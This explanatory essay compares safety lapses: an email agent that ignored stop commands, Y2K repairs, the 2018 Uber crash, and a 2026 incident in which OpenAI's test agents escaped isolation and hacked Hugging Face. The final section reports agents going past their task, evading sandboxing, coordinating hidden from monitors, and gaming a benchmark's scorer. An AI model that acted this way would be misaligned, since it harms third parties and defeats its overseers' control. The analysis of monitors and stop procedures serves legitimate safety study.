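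The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that Yue believed the agent had lost her instruction to ask first when it condensed the conversation history. Agents do this because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Her instruction was part of that text, so it could be lost too. The test inbox was too easy a trial to reveal this problem.

Yue then sent several messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. According to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, another user replied that the single word "stop" would have ended the task. Her screenshots showed several variations on that command, but never the word alone. She called the episode a "rookie mistake". The magazine wondered whether it had happened at all, and the public evidence is mainly her own posts and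 screenshots.

If the reply was correct, OpenClaw had a working stop command that an expert on AI safety did not find in an emergency. The operators at Fukushima had a similar difficulty with a cooling system that none of them had ever used. A stop command ought to work for someone who is panicking and has not read the manual. Yue finally stopped the agent by ending the program on the computer that ran it, which did not depend on the agent interpreting a message correctly. She could do that because the computer was hers and close enough to run to.

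## The year 2000 computer problem

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is probably the best example of a feared software failure that people prevented. In the late 1990s many experts expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent years on repairs, and very little went wrong.

People still disagree about why Y2K caused so little disruption. In a January 2024 YouGov poll of Americans aged 30 and over, 68% called it an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, and 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively.

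### A two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s usually stored only the last two digits of a year because memory was expensive and they didn't expect their programs to last until 2000. Memory on one IBM computer of the early 1960s cost about $1 a byte, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). Newer programs had to exchange data with the old ones, so they used two-digit years too.

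Suppose a bank lent $10,000 on 1 July 1995 at 6% simple interest, due on 1 July 2000. The borrower owes $3,000 in interest for the five years. A program that stores only the last two digits of each year calculates the term as 00 − 95 = −95 years and the interest as −$57,000, as if the bank owed the borrower money. If the program also drops the minus sign, it charges the borrower $57,000.

One repair was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper one, called windowing, kept two digits and used a pivot year to determine the century. With a pivot of 30, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. It then correctly calculates the length of the loan as five years, but it will read 2030 as 1930.

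Embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and traffic lights, caused more dramatic fears. Many measured elapsed time by subtracting one date from another. A pump running at midnight might register a negative or enormous running time and stop. Nobody knew how many chips had this fault, and most were hard to reach or change.

### Who was worried, and when

In December 1998, 34% of Americans expected major problems from Y2K and 56% were at least somewhat concerned, according to Gallup (1999). A year later those figures had fallen to 7% and 29%. But when interviewers read out a list of precautions, 42% still said they had stockpiled food and water or planned to. When Gallup asked people to name their own precautions, only 20% mentioned food and half planned nothing.

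*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), prepared for the Commerce Department, estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K, or $365 per resident. John Koskinen, chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, thought the rest of the world had spent another $100 billion, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), also cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion. These figures are rough, partly because some of the money bought computers that organisations would have needed soon anyway.

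Specialists, managers and legislators worried about the problem before the public did, so public fear probably did not start this work. The Social Security Administration began its repairs in 1989, and a House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing in April 1996. American spending peaked at $32 billion in 1998 and fell to $29 billion in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says*. At the end of 1998, only 39% of Americans told Gallup that they had heard a great deal about the problem.

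Public attention may have mattered more towards the end. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, an opinion column in the *Communications of the ACM*, argued that media hype had stimulated progress in the last six months, and that serious disruption might have followed without it. Brown and Campbell also thought public scrutiny had raised private spending.

Fear was also a danger, because a healthy bank can fail if all its customers withdraw their money at once. In December 1998, 16% of Americans told Gallup they would withdraw all their money. The US government increased its cash reserve from the usual $150 billion to $200 billion, Computerworld's *Y2K* reported, and the feared bank run did not happen.

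### How the work was done

Most organisations began with an inventory of their computer systems, and many found they had never had a complete one. The Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had. Programmers then searched the code for dates. The railway company Union Pacific had 12 million lines to check and expected the conversion to take 200,000 hours of work, or about a minute per line.

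By some estimates, testing accounted for up to half of the total cost. Testers could proof-test a repair by setting the clock forward on a copy of the system and watching what happened. A commenter on *Y2K*, an article by the economist John Quiggin, recalled repeatedly rolling dates forward and back in test versions of payment systems. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a guide that began with tests of single programs and, according to the Senate committee, ended with "end-to-end" tests of a whole chain of connected systems. Testing mattered because repairs often introduced new errors. Some experts found that 5% to 10% of repaired and extensively checked software was still defective.

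Organisations also planned for computer failures. Many had extra staff on duty at midnight and were ready to work by hand. Emergency managers in all fifty states were on duty then too.

Congress and regulators made it embarrassing or expensive to fall behind. A House subcommittee graded federal agencies on public report cards, which the Department of Energy credited with getting senior managers' attention. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) records that the share of the main agencies' critical systems that were ready rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. The Securities and Exchange Commission told public companies that its anti-fraud rules covered their Y2K disclosures, and it took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness. The threat of lawsuits probably helped too, as the consumer advocate Jamie Love said in Democracy Now!'s *The Y2K Crisis That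 Didn't Happen*.

### What failed

Hundreds of systems did fail around the world. GAO and the Senate committee list these among many others:

- A ground station for American spy satellites could not process their data. The Pentagon used backup procedures at reduced capacity until 3 January.
- Equipment that warns pilots of dangerous changes in wind stopped working at eight American sites for about two hours. GAO noted that this could have affected flights in severe weather.
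- Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, received at least 50,475 claims with dates of 1900 or 2099 and returned them.
- Dialysis machines failed in Egypt.
- In Russia's far east, 8,900 people lost their heating when a boiler pump failed.
- In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down.

The committee judged that none of the failures caused serious disruption. It could not verify every report or confirm that Y2K was the cause. Some were probably ordinary breakdowns, since 1% to 2% of American cash machines were out of order or out of cash at any given moment. Other failures were caused by the repairs. For example, new Y2K-ready software put so many errors into Milwaukee's telephone directory that part of it had to be reprinted.

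The committee also thought that many failures had gone unreported. Thirty-two countries told the international monitoring centre that they had had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

The date change also came at a convenient time, on a Saturday, when many organisations had switched equipment off for the night. Umpleby (2001) mentions a report that electricity consumption was only a third of normal. Some power equipment failed, but spare supply covered the loss.

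### Countries that did little

If the repairs prevented a disaster, places that skipped them should have suffered one. Quiggin, then a board member of an Australian government agency, had predicted that they would not. He thought most organisations should "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear. He made an exception for critical systems that depended on exact dates.

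January 2000 went much as he expected. Italy and Russia, which many analysts had thought were badly prepared, had few problems, and so did schools and small businesses. The previous summer, Paraguay's Y2K coordinator had said the government would have to declare martial law. According to the news story *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* (2000), an official of an international banking group admitted that the lack of failures was "plaguing all of us".

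Defenders of the effort reply that countries which started late had help. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which governments set up under the United Nations, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and that automatic tools later cut this to a few cents. Late starters could also look up which equipment others had tested. Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for overtime on Italian paging and radio networks.

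The late starters may also have needed less repair work. American analysts had often assumed that other countries depended on computers as heavily as the United States did. Where railways or power stations still had manual controls, staff could use them if the computers failed. According to the Senate committee, most repairs abroad were temporary and set the computer's clock back to an earlier year. This avoids the fault with little work if nobody needs the correct date.

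### How far the evidence goes

Comparing national spending does not settle the argument. The Cooperation Center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a factor of 159. If "a few pennies" means three cents, the price of repairing a line of code fell by a factor of 33 to 67, so cheaper tools could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The Center also pointed out that some countries depended less on computers, but adjusting for the number of systems should already have removed part of that difference.

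Unrepaired systems in rich countries are better evidence, because those countries depended heavily on computers. American shops that had not installed a free update to their payment software charged some customers twice. Most of the faulty Medicare claims came from providers who had not upgraded. U.S. Homecare, a health company, had to do all its basic work, from billing to payroll, by hand. In France, more than 15% of small businesses had malfunctions in their finance, personnel or production systems. The fault was real, but small organisations could usually recover from it, which supports Quiggin's advice for them.

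Quiggin's case is strongest on embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%. Most of the frightening predictions about power stations and aircraft had depended on the higher figure. But finding this out took a lot of testing, and someone had to pay for the first tests.

Large financial and administrative systems are the hardest to judge. Bell Atlantic, a telephone company that spent nearly $400 million, told Nextgov that its tests had found "some serious issues that needed to be corrected". A software engineer who commented on Quiggin's article had found faults in systems for Australian medical laboratories, where a delay can spoil samples and hold up urgent tests. No major bank or benefits agency seems to have left its main systems alone, so nobody knows how long such an institution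 would have taken to recover, or what would have happened if hundreds had failed in the same week.

On this evidence, the repairs to large systems were probably worth making, and much of the work on chips and small offices was unnecessary. Most people who have judged the effort had a stake in the verdict. The Senate committee and the Cooperation Center had campaigned for the repairs, and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen. Quiggin notes that almost no serious peer-reviewed research compared the costs and benefits of different responses.

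### Why it was easier than most dangers

The deadline was fixed, so managers knew exactly how long they could postpone the work, and everyone would see the result on the same morning. Public attention only had to last a few years, because the main test of most Y2K repairs came on one night. Even temporary repairs, such as setting back a clock, were good enough for that night.

Engineers also knew what the fault was, because subtracting two dates showed them how a computer might go wrong in 2000. Their tests could reproduce the real event closely, which is rarely possible for a blowout or a reactor accident. A few tests even interrupted real services. The emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during a test on 29 December 1999.

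Competitive pressure was weaker than usual because rivals faced the same deadline. A company that took programmers off other projects could expect its competitors to do the same. It also had reason to want other companies' repairs to succeed, since a bank that had repaired all its own systems still needed working telephones and electricity.

According to the President's Council, whose final report GAO cites, companies were at first reluctant to cooperate with rivals because they were used to competing and feared antitrust cases and lawsuits over anything they said about a product's readiness. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that limited these legal risks. Some large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electricity companies held regional conferences on faulty chips and how to test for them.

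Competition still gave companies some reason to skip repairs. Brown and Campbell pointed out that in a crowded market, a company that skipped them and was lucky could gain an advantage over one that had paid for them. In a market with only a few large companies, each tended to copy the others, and they could all pass the cost on to customers. But if a company skipped repairs and its systems failed, it would usually be the first to suffer, because the failures were most likely to affect its own bills, orders and payroll.

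## Emergency braking in self-driving cars

Skipping Y2K repairs mostly put a company's own bills and payroll at risk, but testing self-driving cars on public roads also endangers pedestrians, most of whom have never dealt with the company. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car.

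The car was a Volvo that came from the factory with automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a crash is about to happen. Uber had arranged for this system to turn off whenever Uber's own software was driving.

### Public fear before and after the crash

Most American drivers were already afraid of self-driving cars. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that in regular surveys by AAA, a federation of motoring clubs, the share too afraid to ride in one was 78% in early 2017 and 63% that December. The Cars.com article *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reported that the share rose to 71% in the next annual survey.

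Fear of self-driving cars rose sharply in 2023 and had barely changed by early 2024, when 66% of drivers were afraid and another 25% were unsure, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in the latest AAA survey available, apparently from 2025, 6 in 10 drivers were afraid and 13% would trust such a car. Batur and Pendyala report that only about one in fourteen American adults surveyed in early 2026 had ridden in one.

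AAA asked people about being passengers in self-driving cars. Frightened passengers can refuse to ride, which gives a company a reason to make its cars trustworthy, but pedestrians cannot choose whether to encounter the cars. Uber had also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, before the crash, so customers could no longer put pressure on the company by refusing to ride in them.

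### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes software that used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and then predicted where it would go.

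Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
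| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | She became an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software predicted a collision and began a one-second delay |
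| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The car had slowed a little before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for turning off the factory automatic emergency braking system. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each system might misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent one. No federal rule required automatic emergency braking, so turning it off broke no safety standard.

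These problems were real, but they could be solved. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, its radars used a different frequency, the two systems had an order of priority, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

Uber's software could also brake by itself, but it delayed emergency braking by one second. The delay applied when avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or building up the braking faster than a set rate. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real, and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could still avoid the crash when the delay ended, it braked as hard as Uber allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

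Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. False alarms are common when real dangers are rare, and needless braking can cause accidents. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not report how many of those 25 followed a sudden stop.

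The delay alone does not explain Herzberg's death. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from her when the delay began. Uber let braking build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full force took 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had left. Under those limits, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even if it had started braking without any delay. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph, a speed most pedestrians survive. To miss her entirely, the car would probably have needed software that predicted her path sooner. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software did so and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

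Volvo simulated its factory braking system with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was judging its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a physical test with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would probably have saved Herzberg, or at least given her a much better chance.

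### One operator instead of two

Because the factory braking was off and its own braking was restricted, Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to override the system. This operator had to watch the road with hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites New York Times reporting that some employees had objected on safety grounds. The operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was there to notice a danger.

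The Tempe operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she was not using the tablet just before the crash. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

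The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor supervision and risk assessment, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber banned phones and filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators using phones and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. Afterward, Uber went back to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver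 looks away for several seconds.

### How much the race explains

Uber's leaders thought they were in a race. Travis Kalanick, its chief executive until June 2017, thought the company's survival depended on self-driving cars and was annoyed that it trailed Waymo, Google's former self-driving project. Levine and Somerville reported for Reuters that Kalanick, in a 2018 trial over trade secrets, agreed with the saying that "second place is first loser". In a text, Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, proposed taking "all the shortcuts we can find", according to CBS News.

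Both men had left before Uber removed the second operator, so what they said is weak evidence about that decision. But the pressure continued after they left. Morris reported that Uber planned to start a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, yet its cars struggled to average 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo and General Motors did far better, according to Business Insider.

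Business Insider later reported a possible link between the braking decision and managers' fear that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project. Its investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. The managers planned to impress Khosrowshahi with a test ride. In November 2017 a member of the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a public demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own.

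The engineers gave safety as the reason in their email, because a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if other drivers were not paying attention. Some employees suspected that the aim was also a smoother ride. The emails establish the order of events, but the second motive is an inference, mostly by anonymous people. Both could have been motives, since a car that ignores false alarms is also more comfortable to ride in.

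There is stronger evidence that Uber cut the number of operators per car to speed up testing, because the company said the change let it run more cars. But Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, competed with Uber and used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019), so competition did not force every developer to make this cut.

Before the crash, Uber's top management also received an email warning of frequent accidents involving its self-driving cars, according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). Business Insider reported that a lead safety driver sent the head of the self-driving unit a list of complaints a couple of days before Herzberg died. The drivers' biggest complaint was the change to one operator.

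### Arizona's light rules

In December 2016 California ordered Uber to stop testing in San Francisco until it obtained permits. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, then welcomed the company "with open arms and wide open roads", according to KALW (2018). His 2015 executive order let developers test without applying for permission. The only condition was that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary.

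Light rules made it easier for Uber to test with a single operator, but Waymo and Cruise tested in the Phoenix area under the same rules (Fortune, 2018), so the rules cannot explain why Uber behaved differently from these rivals.

Stricter permits might not have prevented the crash either. California required trained operators who watched the road, as Uber's own policies already did. The NTSB's account of California's rules mentions no requirement for a second operator or for factory emergency braking.

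Ducey called the crash an "unquestionable failure" by Uber and suspended the company's testing, but he did not tighten the rules for anyone else. In November 2019 the NTSB found that other developers could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. In July 2018 Pennsylvania published guidance, strongly influenced by the crash, that asked for either a second operator or extra training for tests above 25 mph. The permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one and used two operators.

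### Waymo's record

Waymo faced the same public fear and now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

Waymo produced this figure itself, and it depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. It is also better evidence about injuries than about deaths. The US has slightly more than one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about three deaths if humans had driven that distance. The figure leaves out dangerous driving that hurts no one, and Waymo's cars did some of that on freeways in 2026.

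On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, where people were working (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said nobody was hurt.

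The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

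This was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in 2026. The department had imposed an earlier restriction after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo tried to correct the problem, but its cars entered work zones again. The regulator was able to stop the cars both times, but the first stop did not lead to a repair that worked.

### Why the two companies differed

In 2026, California's permits let officials stop one dangerous kind of driving before anyone was hurt, without closing the whole service. Permits explain much less about what happened in 2018, when Uber and Waymo were both testing in Arizona and neither needed a permit.

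Reporting rules helped outsiders compare the companies. California required developers to report each year how often their self-driving systems were disengaged, whether by the operator or by the system itself. But the NTSB noted a criticism that a developer could improve its numbers by making the system disengage less readily, which might make testing more dangerous. Federal safety reports were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019, when 62 had California testing permits.

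Commercial risk gave both companies a reason to be careful. Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash, while Waymo and General Motors continued theirs. *Uber CEO* (Jones, 2025) reports that Khosrowshahi said in 2025 that self-driving cars had to be about ten times safer than human drivers for people to trust them. Waymo's own figure is lower, yet the company sells more than half a million rides a week. In a survey reported by F&I Magazine, 53% of respondents would not hail a robotaxi, but a company can still fill its cars with people who would.

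Companies in the same market can also respond differently depending on whether they are ahead or behind. Waymo was ahead in 2018 and had more to lose from a crash. Uber's managers were behind and afraid of losing the whole project, so a delay may have seemed the greater danger to them. This explanation is plausible, but Cruise also trailed Waymo and used two operators, so being behind did not force a company to make Uber's choice.

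Company practice is the best explanation for the difference in 2018. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, rarely checked on its operators, and removed one layer of protection after another while its software was still immature. Google's project seems to have been more cautious. The Verge reported that Levandowski, while he worked there, complained to Google co-founder Larry Page about the team's "risk aversion". In 2019 Waymo was the only company that California had allowed to test without a person in the car, and it had not yet started doing so. But Waymo's internal practice at that time is harder to judge than Uber's, because the NTSB investigated only Uber's.

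## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack ended.

### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may have no solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

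METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack at OpenAI's request. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also reports that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

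Many agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving their tasks. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though a few refused.

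The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

### What METR could and could not examine

Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the period they studied, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report marks a removal. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

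The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. In July, METR had argued that investigators of such incidents should be able to run every model involved and search its training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The investigators did receive about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, covering the great majority of the message board's activity. Most were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of its drafting decisions.

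The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how its staff had responded, so almost everything the public knows about those subjects comes from OpenAI. The company had an interest in looking competent, but it published several facts that make it look bad, and these are probably reliable.

### Which safeguards were in service

OpenAI had plenty of safeguards. Its two August accounts describe what state they were in during the July tests:

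| Safeguard | State during the tests |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet and other agents | On and previously tested, but agents got past it |
| Filters that block dangerous hacking | Off on purpose |
| Instructions and action reviews used in OpenAI's products | Not used |
| Monitors that read a model's written reasoning | Not running on these tests |
| Alerts from network security tools | On |
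| Staff able to stop a test | Available, but did not stop the tests until 20 July |

OpenAI had a sensible reason to turn off the filters. It wanted to know what its models could do at their most capable, and a filter that blocked hacking would have kept it from finding out. Uber also had a technical reason for turning off Volvo's emergency braking. In both cases, the company then depended more on another safeguard. OpenAI relied mainly on isolation, which failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in supporting software.

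Leaving out the monitors is harder to justify. They would not have changed what the models could do, and OpenAI already used them on many of its main training runs and most of its internal programming agents. The company had concentrated on those uses and had not extended the monitors to these tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack, so the estimate probably overstates how effective they are. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had received useful alerts before the attack.

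### Who noticed, and when

During training in late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whom the team told or what anyone did about it.

On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and recognised that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI has not said who gave this advice or why. The agents continued for another week, until they overloaded the service and crashed it late on 4 July.

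That crash led to a proper response. On 5 July investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The investigators took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the routes the agents had found. The staff who responded in June had identified the message board, but those in charge either did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

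Stopping the June test would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from tests that began later. But stopping it might have led someone to connect the June alert with what the other team had seen in May. By 5 July, OpenAI had enough information to keep the hacking tests off until it understood how the agents were cooperating.

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of servers. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Its own AI tools had sorted through security data and flagged the intrusion, according to SecurityBrief UK.

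Nobody at OpenAI had noticed its agents' attack when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about a separate intrusion by agents into its own network. While investigating it, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they connected the two cases. They stopped the ExploitGym tests and told Hugging Face. The agents had regained internet access twelve days earlier, and more than seven weeks had passed since an OpenAI team first saw unauthorised activity.

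OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, was less clear about this order. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarised it as saying that OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams then got in touch. A reader could easily think that OpenAI noticed the attack first or at about the same time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to the week's delay that OpenAI's August report revealed.

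After OpenAI decided to stop, it took time to find everything it needed to shut down. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later they found one more version running and shut that down too. Many organisations preparing for Y2K had discovered a similar problem, that they had no complete list of their own systems.

### What OpenAI changed

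OpenAI tightened its isolation and now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also began writing clearer rules for who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

The most important change for the people on call is that, after the most severe alerts, they now have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a good reason to let it continue. In 1983, Salem's operators received similar instructions to shut down the reactor first and investigate afterwards.

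A 30-minute limit is short enough to matter in an attack that takes 13 hours to spread, but it may be harder to follow when alerts are common. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If the monitors wrongly raised a severe alert for one agent in a thousand, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms, and checking each for half an hour would take ten hours. OpenAI's August accounts give no false alarm rate and report no drill in which staff practised stopping a large test.

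OpenAI was still building some of the tools in August, including one to halt every test of a given type at once and another to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. It was also still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some of these warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in a shorter account published the same day that they "should have".

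OpenAI also paused part of its training of the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

### California's lawsuit

On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

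Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored obvious signs that agents had already escaped. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports two further allegations:

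- OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It then obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents. It answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

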